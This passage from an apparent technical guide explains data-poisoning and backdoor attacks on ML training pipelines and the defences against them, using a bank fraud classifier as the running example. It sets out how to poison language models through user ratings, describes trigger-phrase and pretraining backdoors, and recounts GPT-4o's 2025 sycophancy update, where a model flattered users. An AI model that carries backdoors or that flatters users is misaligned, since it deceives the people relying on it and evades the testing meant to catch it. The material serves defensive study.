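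Their remedy is to compare hashes at download and discard any image that does not match. This works against split-view poisoning, but it also discards many good images, because websites resize, crop and re-encode them for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The check would discard 62% of the available images, very few of which are probably poisoned. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. The bank avoids this problem because it stores the payments themselves and has no reason to alter them after release.

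The maintainers adopted one of these controls, but unevenly. By the time Carlini and colleagues revised their paper, the maintainers of six of the ten collections had added SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers had also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. Three collections published after the paper first appeared did not include hashes.

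Some datasets already had hashes, but these protected almost nobody. PubFig and FaceScrub published hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, had hashes of the web addresses and captions but not of the images, so a swapped image would have passed. An auditor should therefore ask what each hash covers and which program stops when a hash doesn't match.

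The other attack concerns Wikipedia, which publishes complete copies of its articles for developers to use. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a copy made during those minutes keeps it permanently. In a frontrunning attack, the attacker times an edit to fall just before the copy. The English Wikipedia started a copy on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through the articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed. An attacker could thus predict the time tᵢ at which the copying program would reach article i:

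tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the start of the current copy, and "prev" marks the times from the previous one. If the program reached an article six hours into the previous copy, it will probably take about six hours again. Most of the researchers' predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. They combined these errors with records of how quickly editors had reversed past edits, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits to test these estimates. Blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would lower the figures, while repeated attempts on one article would raise the chance of poisoning it.

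Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period. If copying takes 24 hours and a malicious edit survives for 2.5 hours, the average that Carlini and colleagues give, the chance of copying the edit before it is reversed is 2.5 / 24, or about 10%. The protection weakens if the attacker has many accounts and keeps restoring the edit. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Editors would reverse 90% of malicious edits during a one-day review, compared with 50% during a five-minute review. Neither method stops an edit that looks valid to a human reader, and neglected articles would remain easier targets.

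Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, published live progress figures for each copy, which made the timing easier to predict. *Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises developers to weigh the benefits of publishing such details against their value to an attacker. Secrecy would help, but a holding period works even when the attacker knows the schedule. The bank's quarantine for new payments relies on the same kind of delay.

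Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In May 2025 NSA still said the copies were made twice a month at known times, which suggests that the schedule had not changed, although it may have taken this from the paper.

Hashes and delays offer little protection for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to hash and no moderators to correct it. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker has to control many of them. NSA repeats this suggestion and advises organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

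## Letting production data into training

If a bank never let production data into training, its fraud classifier would soon recognise only old kinds of fraud. Thieves change methods when one stops working, and the first examples of the new method appear among live payments. Spammers likewise change their wording, and a recommendation model can learn nothing about a new product until people start buying it. OWASP recommends separating training data from production data in its entry on data poisoning, but recommends regular retraining on updated and verified data in ML08, its entry on model skewing. These recommendations seem to conflict, and they are compatible only if "separating" means checking every production record before it enters training.

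Developers of chatbots and coding assistants need production data to find out which answers people like. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model partly on programmers' reactions to the model's work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. OpenAI stated in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in teaching its models how to behave.

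### How users come to write the labels

In a feedback loop, people's use of a model supplies labels for its next version. For example, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code editor modified to report a suggestion as accepted when the programmer presses Tab, and as not accepted if ten seconds pass or the programmer makes another edit. The training program uses each report as a reward, so anyone using the editor can influence the model through the suggestions they accept.

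The bank gets its labels in much the same way. If a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank labels it "fraud", and if nobody complains, it labels the payment "legitimate". Suppose the bank also sends a text message when the classifier blocks a payment, and treats the answer "yes, that was me" as proof that the payment was honest. The attacker can exploit this without access to the training store, by having accomplices pay the merchant with their own cards and answer "yes" whenever the bank asks. Most of the money returns to the attacker as the merchant's takings.

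In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) uses "model skewing" to mean polluting training data to shift the boundary between what a classifier accepts and rejects. In OWASP's example, a would-be borrower sends a lender false feedback about past loans so that the retrained model will approve their application. The fraud attack is a narrow case of skewing, since it moves the boundary at only one merchant.

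### Tay and the Gmail campaigns

The best-known case, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay, is a doubtful example. Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016 and shut it down about 16 hours later because it was posting racist messages. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces case records from MITRE ATLAS (a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems), classes the incident as poisoning. According to this record, Tay used its conversations as training data, and users skewed that data with offensive language and a "repeat after me" function.

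Microsoft's own statements were narrower. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed a coordinated effort "to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and did not mention training. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that Microsoft did not disclose the exact flaw. It also says that users had asked Tay to repeat some of the messages, while others were Tay's own. A chatbot can repeat a sentence on request without learning anything from it. Tay is therefore weak evidence about retraining, though it is good evidence that strangers will organise against a public system within hours.

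The Gmail case is better evidence, because it comes from the defender and clearly concerns training labels. Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead the filter. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say how many accounts were involved or whether any attempt moved the filter, so the case shows that attackers use this route but not how well it works. Experiments on a smaller filter suggest it can work very well. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes filter useless by controlling only 1% of its training messages.

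### Poisoning a language model through its ratings

A user may be able to poison a chatbot just by prompting it and rating its answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied this attack in *LLM Hypnosis*. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when the false one appears. If the company later trains on these ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to people who ask an ordinary question.

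Hillel and colleagues built sets of such ratings, mixed them with ordinary feedback and used the mixture to train open models with seven billion parameters. They mainly used KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. They also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. The table gives the main results.

| Planted content | Training method | Poisoned ratings | Form of the test | Poisoned answers after training |
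|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 65% (5% before) |
| False financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 81% (34% with no poison) |
| False financial news | KTO | 100, plus 10,000 clean | Choice of two answers | 73% (34% with no poison) |
| Insecure program code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | Open question | 60% |
| Invented facts | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | 16% |
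| An invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two answers | 11% |
| An invented animal | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | Open question | 5% |

The third row should worry a company that relies on its honest users to outnumber the dishonest ones. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack's success depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned ratings. They suspect that most honest ratings concern other subjects and do nothing to cancel the poisoned ones. The bank's formula p = k / (k + m) has the same property, since it does not include payments at other merchants. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine test of ability would not have revealed the attack.

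The attack was much weaker on the open questions, which are closer to real use. With 5,000 ratings or fewer, the models went back to their original answers about the invented animal and the news, even when 40% of the ratings were poisoned. Insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the models could already write it. Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO and KTO results as comparable, which is hard to accept when one figure is 11% and the other 65%. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test.

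Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker has more power because they write both answers in each poisoned pair. The attacker aimed to make a model criticise AI, unasked, whenever the subject came up. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, DPO produced this behaviour in 30% of tests on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model, although both had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) offers a general reason for such results, which is that a preference between two answers affects a model's behaviour less directly and less predictably than a numerical reward does.

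Ratings can also do damage without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have combined to cause this, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The ratings probably made the shift worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

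### A gate between production and training

The bank needs a gate that lets recent payments into training but makes it expensive for an attacker to send 500 false ones. This gate has seven steps, most of which cost the bank little. The settings are examples, which a real bank would replace with figures from its own records.

Every new record first goes into the quarantine store, under the write permissions already described. The data checks there should not discard records just because they look malformed. Cursor's developers at first dropped training examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to a tool, and Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because that let it avoid the penalty for failing. A bank that drops payments with a missing field would never train on fraudulent payments that lack the field, which thieves could exploit. The bank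 should repair these records or send them to a person.

Records then wait until most disputes have arrived. Suppose that half of the outstanding disputes come in every 15 days. After d days, the share of frauds that still carry the label "legitimate" is

u(d) = 2^(−d/15)

After 30 days, 25% of the fraud labels are still uncorrected, falling to about 6% after 60 days and under 2% after 90. The bank might choose 60 days, because another month would correct less than 5% of the fraud labels. Waiting doesn't expose staged payments, which nobody will dispute, but the attacker has to keep the merchant account open for two months, which gives investigators time to notice a pattern. PromptRiskDB includes a case in which someone sent many variants of one ransomware program to a virus-sharing platform in a short time. Some variants could not run but were still classed as ransomware. Comparing the variants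 revealed the pattern, since all had the same compile time and their code was between 74% and 98% similar.

The next step is to get labels from someone other than the user. OWASP recommends digital signatures and checksums to verify feedback, but a signature proves only which account sent it, and the accomplices' accounts are real. The bank needs evidence that neither the cardholder nor the merchant controls, such as a courier's delivery record or a link between the cards and the merchant's owner. If an investigator can check 40 payments a day, the bank gets only about 800 independent labels a month from each investigator. It should therefore check mostly payments that the current model scored as likely fraud and the user called legitimate. Bursztein warns against giving too much weight to errors that users report, and the attacker's 500 payments would mostly be such "errors". The bank should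 also check a smaller random sample of the remaining payments, to guard against an attacker who has learned to keep the model's fraud scores low.

### What a cap per contributor achieves

Bursztein's first recommendation against skewing is to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. The simplest way is a cap. If each account may contribute c records per training cycle, an attacker who wants m records in the training set after T cycles needs

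A = m / (c · T)

accounts, rounded up. At five records per account per cycle, 500 poisoned records need 100 accounts in one cycle, or 10 accounts over ten cycles. But 21 records were enough to bring the merchant's fraud proportion below half, so the table includes that number too.

| Cap per account per cycle | Accounts for 500 records in one cycle | For 500 records over ten cycles | For 21 records in one cycle | For 21 records over ten cycles |
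|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 50 | 21 | 3 |
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 25 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A cap of five per account looks strict against the large attack but does very little against the small one. It would be more useful against the rating attack on language models, where an attacker would need 20 accounts instead of one to submit the 100 poisoned ratings in the table of results. A lower cap requires the attacker to use more accounts, but it also discards more useful training data from regular customers.

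An attacker can get around a cap that resets every cycle by waiting. The bank could limit this by training only on the last six cycles, so that ten accounts never have more than 300 records in the training set at once. But this would also remove old frauds, and the 20 genuine ones at this merchant are the only evidence against the attacker. The decaying weights that Bursztein suggests as an alternative to a cap are probably better. Suppose an account's first record counts fully in the training loss, its second counts half, its third a quarter, and so on for the life of the account. No account's total weight can then reach 2, so outweighing the 20 genuine frauds takes at least 11 accounts, however long the attacker waits. To avoid losing most of what loyal customers provide, the bank could apply the decay only to records where the user's label contradicts the model.

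Attackers can also buy accounts. Bursztein says limits per account and per address have been a major cause of the black market in both. A cap therefore makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it, and the price depends on how hard accounts are to get. Card accounts that require an identity check should cost more than email accounts. The bank can raise the price further by ignoring feedback from accounts less than, say, six months old.

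A payment's "contributor" can be the merchant as well as the cardholder. If a hundred accounts each make five payments to the same merchant, a count by cardholder looks harmless, but a count by merchant shows all 500. The bank can keep every confirmed fraud and draw the "legitimate" records at random up to each merchant's usual volume. Sampling all payments at the same rate would not help, since it would reduce the planted and genuine records in the same proportion. If this merchant normally has 50 payments a month and now has 550, a draw of 50 will contain about 45 planted ones. The fraud proportion in the group is then 20 / (20 + 45), or 31%, compared with 4% without the quota. That may be high enough for the bank to go on blocking the payments. A second month of the same attack would lower it to 18%, so the quota does little more than give investigators more time. It also makes the model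 slower to learn about honest merchants that are growing fast.

### Comparing the new model with the old one

After retraining, the bank runs the old and new models on the same fixed data, which the next section explains how to build. Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends making this comparison and looking for worse results in specific areas. These matter more than the average because a backdoor at one merchant hardly changes the overall detection rate. But if the bank rescores that merchant's 20 known frauds with the new model, their average score may fall from nearly 100% to 4%. The merchant would probably top a list ranked by how far scores fell.

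Bursztein also suggests a "dark launch", in which the old and new models both score live traffic and the company compares their outputs. If the bank acts only on the old model's scores, it can see where the two disagree before the new model affects any customer.

An attacker can avoid triggering the alarm by poisoning the data slowly. Suppose the bank investigates any merchant whose score on known frauds drops by more than ten percentage points from one cycle to the next, and the attacker plants two records per cycle. The proportion falls from 100% to 91%, then to 83%, and reaches 50% after ten cycles, never dropping by more than about nine points in one cycle. One account could do this without exceeding the cap of five. The bank should therefore also compare each new model with one from a year earlier, or require every release to reach a fixed minimum score.

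The last step is a limited release, in which the new model decides on perhaps 5% of payments for two weeks while the old one handles the rest. A larger share would reveal faults sooner but expose more customers to them. Fewer than half of the fraud disputes will have arrived after two weeks, but a longer trial would delay the update further. A limited release is good at catching accidents and sabotage, but it will rarely catch a backdoor, because a sensible attacker waits for the full release before using it.

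OpenAI's flattering update passed a gate of this kind. The tests on fixed data generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. No test measured flattery, and the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had probably contributed to the problem. A bank would make the same mistake if it judged the new classifier by how few customers complained, because the accomplices do not complain. The measure of success in a limited release should come from the independent labels.

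### The price of waiting, and rules as a faster route

With these settings, an example of a new kind of fraud waits 60 days in quarantine and up to 30 more for the next monthly cycle. The model trained on it then spends 14 days in limited release, so it reaches all customers 74 to 104 days after the fraudulent payment. Thieves can steal a great deal in that time, and a bank that loses more to new fraud than to poisoning might reasonably object that the gate costs more than it saves.

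Urgent changes do not have to go through retraining. A bank analyst who sees a new fraud pattern in the morning can write a rule by the afternoon, for example one that blocks payments above $500 at merchants less than a month old. Anyone can read the rule, and the bank can remove it in a minute. When its model's flattery became obvious on Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, late that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, a process that took about 24 hours. Gmail combines its classifiers with a reputation system and other mechanisms, so it does not depend on one model learning everything in time.

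Rules are cruder than a trained model. The rule about new merchants would also block honest shops in their first month, and thieves may soon learn the limit. Attackers can also try to provoke rules. Bursztein calls this the weaponization of feedback and describes a black-market post about using Google against a competitor. If enough false complaints can get a merchant blocked, someone will send them. A rule should therefore need a second person's approval and have an expiry date. The fast route should also allow only rules that block payments, so that someone who misuses it can annoy customers but cannot let stolen cards through.

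The bank can also shorten the delay for some training records. The fraud attack depends on frauds being labelled "legitimate", so frauds that an investigator has confirmed could skip the 60-day wait. Cardholders' unconfirmed complaints should still wait, because they could include the false complaints just mentioned.

Some systems cannot wait at all. Cursor can release an improved Composer model as often as every five hours, because training works best on data that the current model produced, and it has reported a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, its code-completion model. This leaves little time to notice an attack. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning 1% of 6,000 training records was enough to corrupt a safety filter of the type companies retrain automatically on newly observed attacks. Cursor tests each new version of Composer and releases it only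 if there is no significant regression. It could also limit the data it takes from each account and compare each new version with a much older model. Neither would slow the cycle much, since neither requires waiting for more evidence.

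## Building a validation set the attacker has not touched

Splitting records at random does not give the bank an independent check on its training data. If the attacker's records arrive before the split, about 50 of them land in the validation set, with the same false label as the 400 in the training set. Suppose the bank is choosing between two classifiers that differ only on fraud-like payments at this merchant. The backdoored classifier lets them through, and the clean one blocks them. The validation set holds 52 such payments, 50 planted and two genuine frauds. The backdoored classifier is wrong about the two frauds. The clean one catches both, but the bank counts its other 50 blocks as errors, so it seems to make 48 more mistakes.

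The planted records also distort the blocking threshold. In the earlier example, the bank limited itself to blocking 0.1% of the validation payments labelled "legitimate", or 99 payments. The clean classifier blocks 50 planted records, which count towards that limit, so the bank has to raise the threshold and miss real fraud at other merchants. Even a careful team with no dishonest member would choose the backdoored classifier.

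A larger random validation set would not help, because the number of planted records grows with it. Cross-validation, in which a team divides its data into perhaps ten parts and validates on each in turn, also fails, because each part contains about 50 planted records. *Mithridates* (2023), a paper on choosing training settings that resist backdoors, warns that the data used to choose them may contain backdoored inputs.

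### Where trusted records come from

The bank needs a trusted set, which is a small group of records whose origin and labels it has checked using a source the suspected attacker cannot alter. It can use payments it recorded itself if it suspects a dishonest supplier, or a snapshot of its data from before the attack if it suspects staged payments.

Old records don't include new kinds of fraud. AWS's *Splits and data leakage* describes a grocery-demand model trained on 2019 data and tested on data from January to March 2020. The model would probably score well and then fail, because the pandemic changed what people bought. AWS suggests an additional test set of recent records. The bank could likewise build its validation set from a large set of older records and a smaller set of recent ones that have been through the 60-day quarantine.

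The trusted set also needs independent labels, and each investigator can check only about 800 payments a month. Only 1% of payments are fraud, so a random sample with 1,000 frauds contains 100,000 payments and would take one investigator over ten years to check. If the bank instead draws 1,000 payments already labelled "fraud" and 1,000 labelled "legitimate", the work takes two and a half months.

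This smaller sample has two weaknesses. A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments will block only about one of the 1,000 in the sample, which is too few to set a threshold by. And a fraud falsely labelled "legitimate" will probably not be among the 1,000 drawn from that group. The bank can reduce both problems by keeping all 99,000 ordinary validation payments labelled "legitimate" and checking only the suspicious ones by hand. It could check the 200 that the new model scores as most fraud-like and the 200 that a year-old model does, which would take at most two weeks. The threshold depends on roughly the top hundred of the new model's scores, so an attacker could no longer move it by planting blatant frauds. The old model has not learned the backdoor, so it would rank the 50 planted payments high.

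McGraw and colleagues warn that when training, validation and test sets differ too much, a model may appear to do something that it does not. A trusted set from another source or period will differ somewhat from the training data, so the bank should use it mainly to compare models and be cautious about treating the score as a forecast of performance on live payments.

### Why cleaning a suspect set is not enough

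A bank with no second source might try to pick out the clean records from the data it has, but many defences that rely on a trusted set fail if even a few poisoned records get into it. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five such defences on standard image collections, first with a clean trusted set and then with a slightly poisoned one.

| Defence | Poison in the trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Poisoned trusted set | Guessing or no defence |
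|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, which finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD, which finds backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Area under the ROC curve, a score for telling two groups apart | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
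| MW-Net, which trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a dramatic deterioration with less than 1% poison, but only I-BAU failed below 1%, at 0.8%. Two other defences failed at exactly 1%, Neural Cleanse failed at 3%, and MW-Net kept more than half of its benefit at 20%. Still, one poisoned image in 100 made the Frequency Detector much worse than guessing. The bank's random validation set is only 0.05% poisoned, far below these levels, but the attacker planted 50 of its 52 records of the relevant kind.

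People cannot reliably clean a set to this standard. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 photographs, 100 of them poisoned. The experts missed about 8% of the poisoned photographs when the attack changed only the label, about 11% when it changed both image and label, and over 86% when it changed only the image, which is close to the 90% expected from random choice. They also rejected 9% of the clean photographs. The study used one collection of low-resolution images, so the rates may not carry over to payments. But an investigator who looks only at a payment's fields has a similar problem, because the attacker chose those fields to look ordinary.

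Automatic methods were no better. Against one backdoor attack that leaves labels correct, the best of five existing methods selected target-class images that were 94% clean, compared with 90% for random selection. The worst method selected no clean images.

Zeng and colleagues propose a method of their own, Meta-Sift. It looks for a subset B such that a model trained on B does as badly as possible on everything outside it:

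maximise over B: Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ_B), yᵢ), summed over the records i outside B

θ_B are the parameters learned from B. If B is clean, the model has not been trained on the planted pattern, so its loss on the poisoned records is high. Trying every subset would take far too long, so the program gives each record a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights during training, repeats this with different random seeds, and keeps the records with the highest combined weights. The selected sets were entirely clean under a wide range of attacks.

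Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned examples are a minority and look different to a model. Unusual but legitimate payments look different too, so Meta-Sift would tend to leave them out, and the bank would test its classifier on easy cases. The method is a reasonable fallback for a company that trains its models entirely on web data, but a bank that can trace where its payments came from should do that first.

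### Keeping customers on one side with a keyed hash

Trusted records still give a misleading score if copies of them are in the training set. AWS warns that duplicates can end up in several sets and lead a team to mistake memorisation for real learning. The bank should also look for near-duplicates, such as payments at the same merchant whose amounts differ by a few cents. It should delete the training copy and keep the trusted one. If it deleted the trusted copy instead, an attacker could remove a genuine fraud from the trusted set by making a payment that resembles it.

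One customer's payments also resemble each other, because people shop at the same places at the same hours. All of a customer's records should therefore be on the same side of the split. A keyed hash does this without a list of assignments. An ordinary hash turns a customer's number into another number that looks random, but anyone who knows the method can repeat the calculation. A keyed hash also mixes in a secret key K, so only someone who holds the key can compute the result. With HMAC, the standard construction, the bank calculates

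b = HMAC(K, customer number) mod 100

where "mod 100" means the remainder after division by 100. Customers with b from 0 to 79 go to training, those from 80 to 89 to validation, and those from 90 to 99 to the test set. The same customer gets the same answer every month and for every data source, including the trusted one. If the bank instead reshuffled all its records each month, about 80% of the records in the new validation set would have been in the previous month's training set.

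The key matters because an attacker may want to choose which dataset their data lands in. The earlier attack on the blocking threshold needs 100 blatant frauds labelled "legitimate" in the validation set. An attacker who cannot predict the split has to plant about 1,000, and the 900 that land elsewhere may attract attention. With an unkeyed hash, a gang holding a list of bought accounts could work out which ones fall in the validation range and use only those. McGraw and colleagues similarly warn that random splits are at risk if an attacker can easily control the source of randomness, and they encourage cryptographic sources.

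The bank can keep the key K in the signing service that already holds its manifest keys, so the data engineers never see it. If K leaks, the bank should apply a new key only to new customers. Applying the new key to everyone would move most of the old validation customers into training and fill the validation set with old training customers.

Grouping by customer does not stop the fraud attack. A hundred accomplices who make five payments each will be split about 80, 10 and 10, which again puts about 50 planted records in a validation set drawn from the same data. Grouping by merchant would keep all 500 planted records together, along with the 20 genuine frauds. There is an 80% chance that they all go to training, where the attack works as before, but then no planted record can distort the validation score. Grouping by both is rarely possible, because shared customers and merchants link nearly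 every record into one group. Customer grouping is the better default for an ordinary split, but the trusted set is then needed to protect against planted records at a single merchant.

### Who may use the set, and how often

The bank should freeze and sign the trusted set before it trains the first candidate, so that nobody can choose records that suit a particular model. The training account cannot read the set, so developers submit a model to the evaluation account and get back a score.

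A developer can also use scores to learn which records are in the validation set. Suppose a dishonest developer submits a classifier, then resubmits it with an added rule that approves every payment at one merchant. If the share of frauds caught falls by 0.2 percentage points, the set contains two frauds at that merchant that the classifier caught before. If the share does not change, the set probably contains none that it caught, and this check would miss a backdoor at that merchant. The evaluation job should therefore round scores to whole percentage points, log every request and limit each developer to a fixed number of requests a month. Rounding will hide a 0.2-point change most of the time.

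Honest overuse of held-out data appears to be a smaller problem than textbooks suggest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) compared tuning model settings on a validation set with tuning them directly on the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated scores significantly but mildly on every benchmark. The ranking of the models barely changed, and the best model kept its place in every case observed. The limit on requests is therefore mainly a defence against someone who is looking for gaps.

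A larger validation set still needs to be kept secret. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), a simulated attacker optimised poisoned training records against the trusted validation set. Without regularization (a penalty that keeps a model simple), a larger validation set made the attack stronger on two image collections, because the poison no longer overfitted to a few records. With regularization, the best size could depend on the task.

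### How small a fault the set can reveal

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of the frauds in a trusted set of 1,000. This share is its recall, r. Another 1,000 frauds from the same population would give a slightly different figure, and the typical size of the difference is the standard error:

SE = √(r(1 − r) / n) = √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points

By the usual convention, a drop is distinguishable from chance only if it exceeds about two standard errors, which here is about 2 points. Even a true drop of 1.9 points would produce a measured drop that large only about half the time.

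| Frauds in the set | Standard error (points) | Smallest drop that stands out (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 86,000 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

How precisely the bank can measure recall depends only on the number of frauds in the validation set, so the 99,000 legitimate payments don't help. For data sets of more than a million records, AWS mentions a split of 90%, 5% and 5%, and it advises having enough validation data to draw statistically significant conclusions. With a million payments, a 5% validation set would contain only 500 frauds, and the bank could lose 2.5 percentage points of recall without noticing.

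Running the old and new models on the same frauds gives a more precise comparison, because frauds that both catch or both miss cancel out. If the models disagree on d of n frauds, the standard error of the difference is at most √d / n. With 30 disagreements among 1,000 frauds it is at most 0.55 points, so a drop of 1.1 points is noticeable, at about two standard errors or more. This works only if the validation set stays the same from one month to the next.

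The fraud attack lowers recall by 0.2 points, which is still below this limit. The bank would need about 86,000 frauds to detect a drop that small in overall recall, and it has 10,000 in all its data.

Checking each merchant separately works much better. AWS recommends additional test sets for particular kinds of record, which it calls slices, such as the applicants in one city for a credit model. If the 1,000 frauds are spread evenly over 500 merchants, each merchant has two, and a classifier with 90% recall has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance of missing both. It will therefore miss both frauds at about five merchants by chance, and the attacker's merchant will be a sixth. An investigator can examine six merchants in a few days. If the frauds were spread over 1,000 merchants, with one each, the classifier would miss the only fraud at about a hundred of them by chance, and the list would be of little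 use. The bank should therefore add known frauds to the trusted set for the merchants where a backdoor would be most profitable.

### Why a backdoor passes

Checking slices works in the fraud example because the trigger is a merchant code, and some genuine frauds carry the same code. Most triggers do not occur in genuine data at all. If q is the share of validation records that contain the trigger, the error the bank measures is

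e = (1 − q) · e_clean + q · e_trigger

A clean validation set has q = 0, so the result does not depend on e_trigger, however large the set is. The bank has the same problem with a new merchant that has no recorded frauds.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) were the first to set this out, in *BadNets*. They imagined a user who hires someone else to train a model, tests it on validation data that the trainer never sees, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. They then built backdoored models that would pass this test. For handwritten digits, they tried all 90 ways of making a model misread one digit as another when a single bright pixel appeared in the corner. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over the normal 0.5%, and sometimes fell. With the pixel present, the model gave the attacker's answer at least 99.9% of the time.

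They also trained models to recognise US traffic signs, with a small sticker as the trigger that made the models classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Model | Accuracy on clean signs, average | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
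| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the three backdoored models would pass validation, and the flower model's average accuracy is slightly higher than the clean model's. But all three are worse at recognising clean speed-limit signs, the bomb model by 12 points. Some of this may be chance, but a team that measured accuracy separately for each type of sign would have had a reason to investigate. The researchers also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

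*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that answers questions such as the capital of Peru correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. If the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user. The backdoor works nearly every time, but accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%, so a tester would have to guess the phrase to notice the backdoor.

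*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors in models during pretraining and then put the models through several further stages of training. On an ordinary test of writing shell commands, the backdoored models performed as well as clean ones and never showed the planted behaviour after any later stage. On prompts that resembled the attacker's but lacked the trigger, they showed it in at most 0.06% of samples.

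Some backdoors do leave traces. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored language models, includes some that deviate strongly on tests of truthfulness and some whose safety rules had become easier to bypass in general. A team that measures only the main task would miss these changes. The team also needs a baseline, and ToxScreen assumes the defender has no clean model of the same family. The bank is better off if it still has a classifier from before the attack.

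### Testing records before they enter training

A trusted set can also help the bank judge individual records. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed a method called reject on negative impact. For each new email, the program

1. draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from the mail it already has,
2. trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new email,
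3. counts how many more of the 50 messages the second filter gets wrong,
4. repeats this five times and rejects the new email if the average harm is too large.

It caught every email in the attack that fills spam with ordinary words, and rejected none of 120 normal spam messages. Training on an attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for a normal spam message. The experiment was small, and Nelson and colleagues call it preliminary. The method also depends on the existing mail being clean, because the 50 validation messages came from it.

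The method failed against focused attacks, which aim to block one particular future email. Such an attack hardly changes the filter's results on other messages, so testing on the validation messages doesn't reveal the harm. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) objects more generally that poisoned data need not affect performance on a test set, and also calls the method sample-inefficient. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes a targeted version that measures only the effect on one chosen prediction, and points out that both versions can miss records that do harm only in combination.

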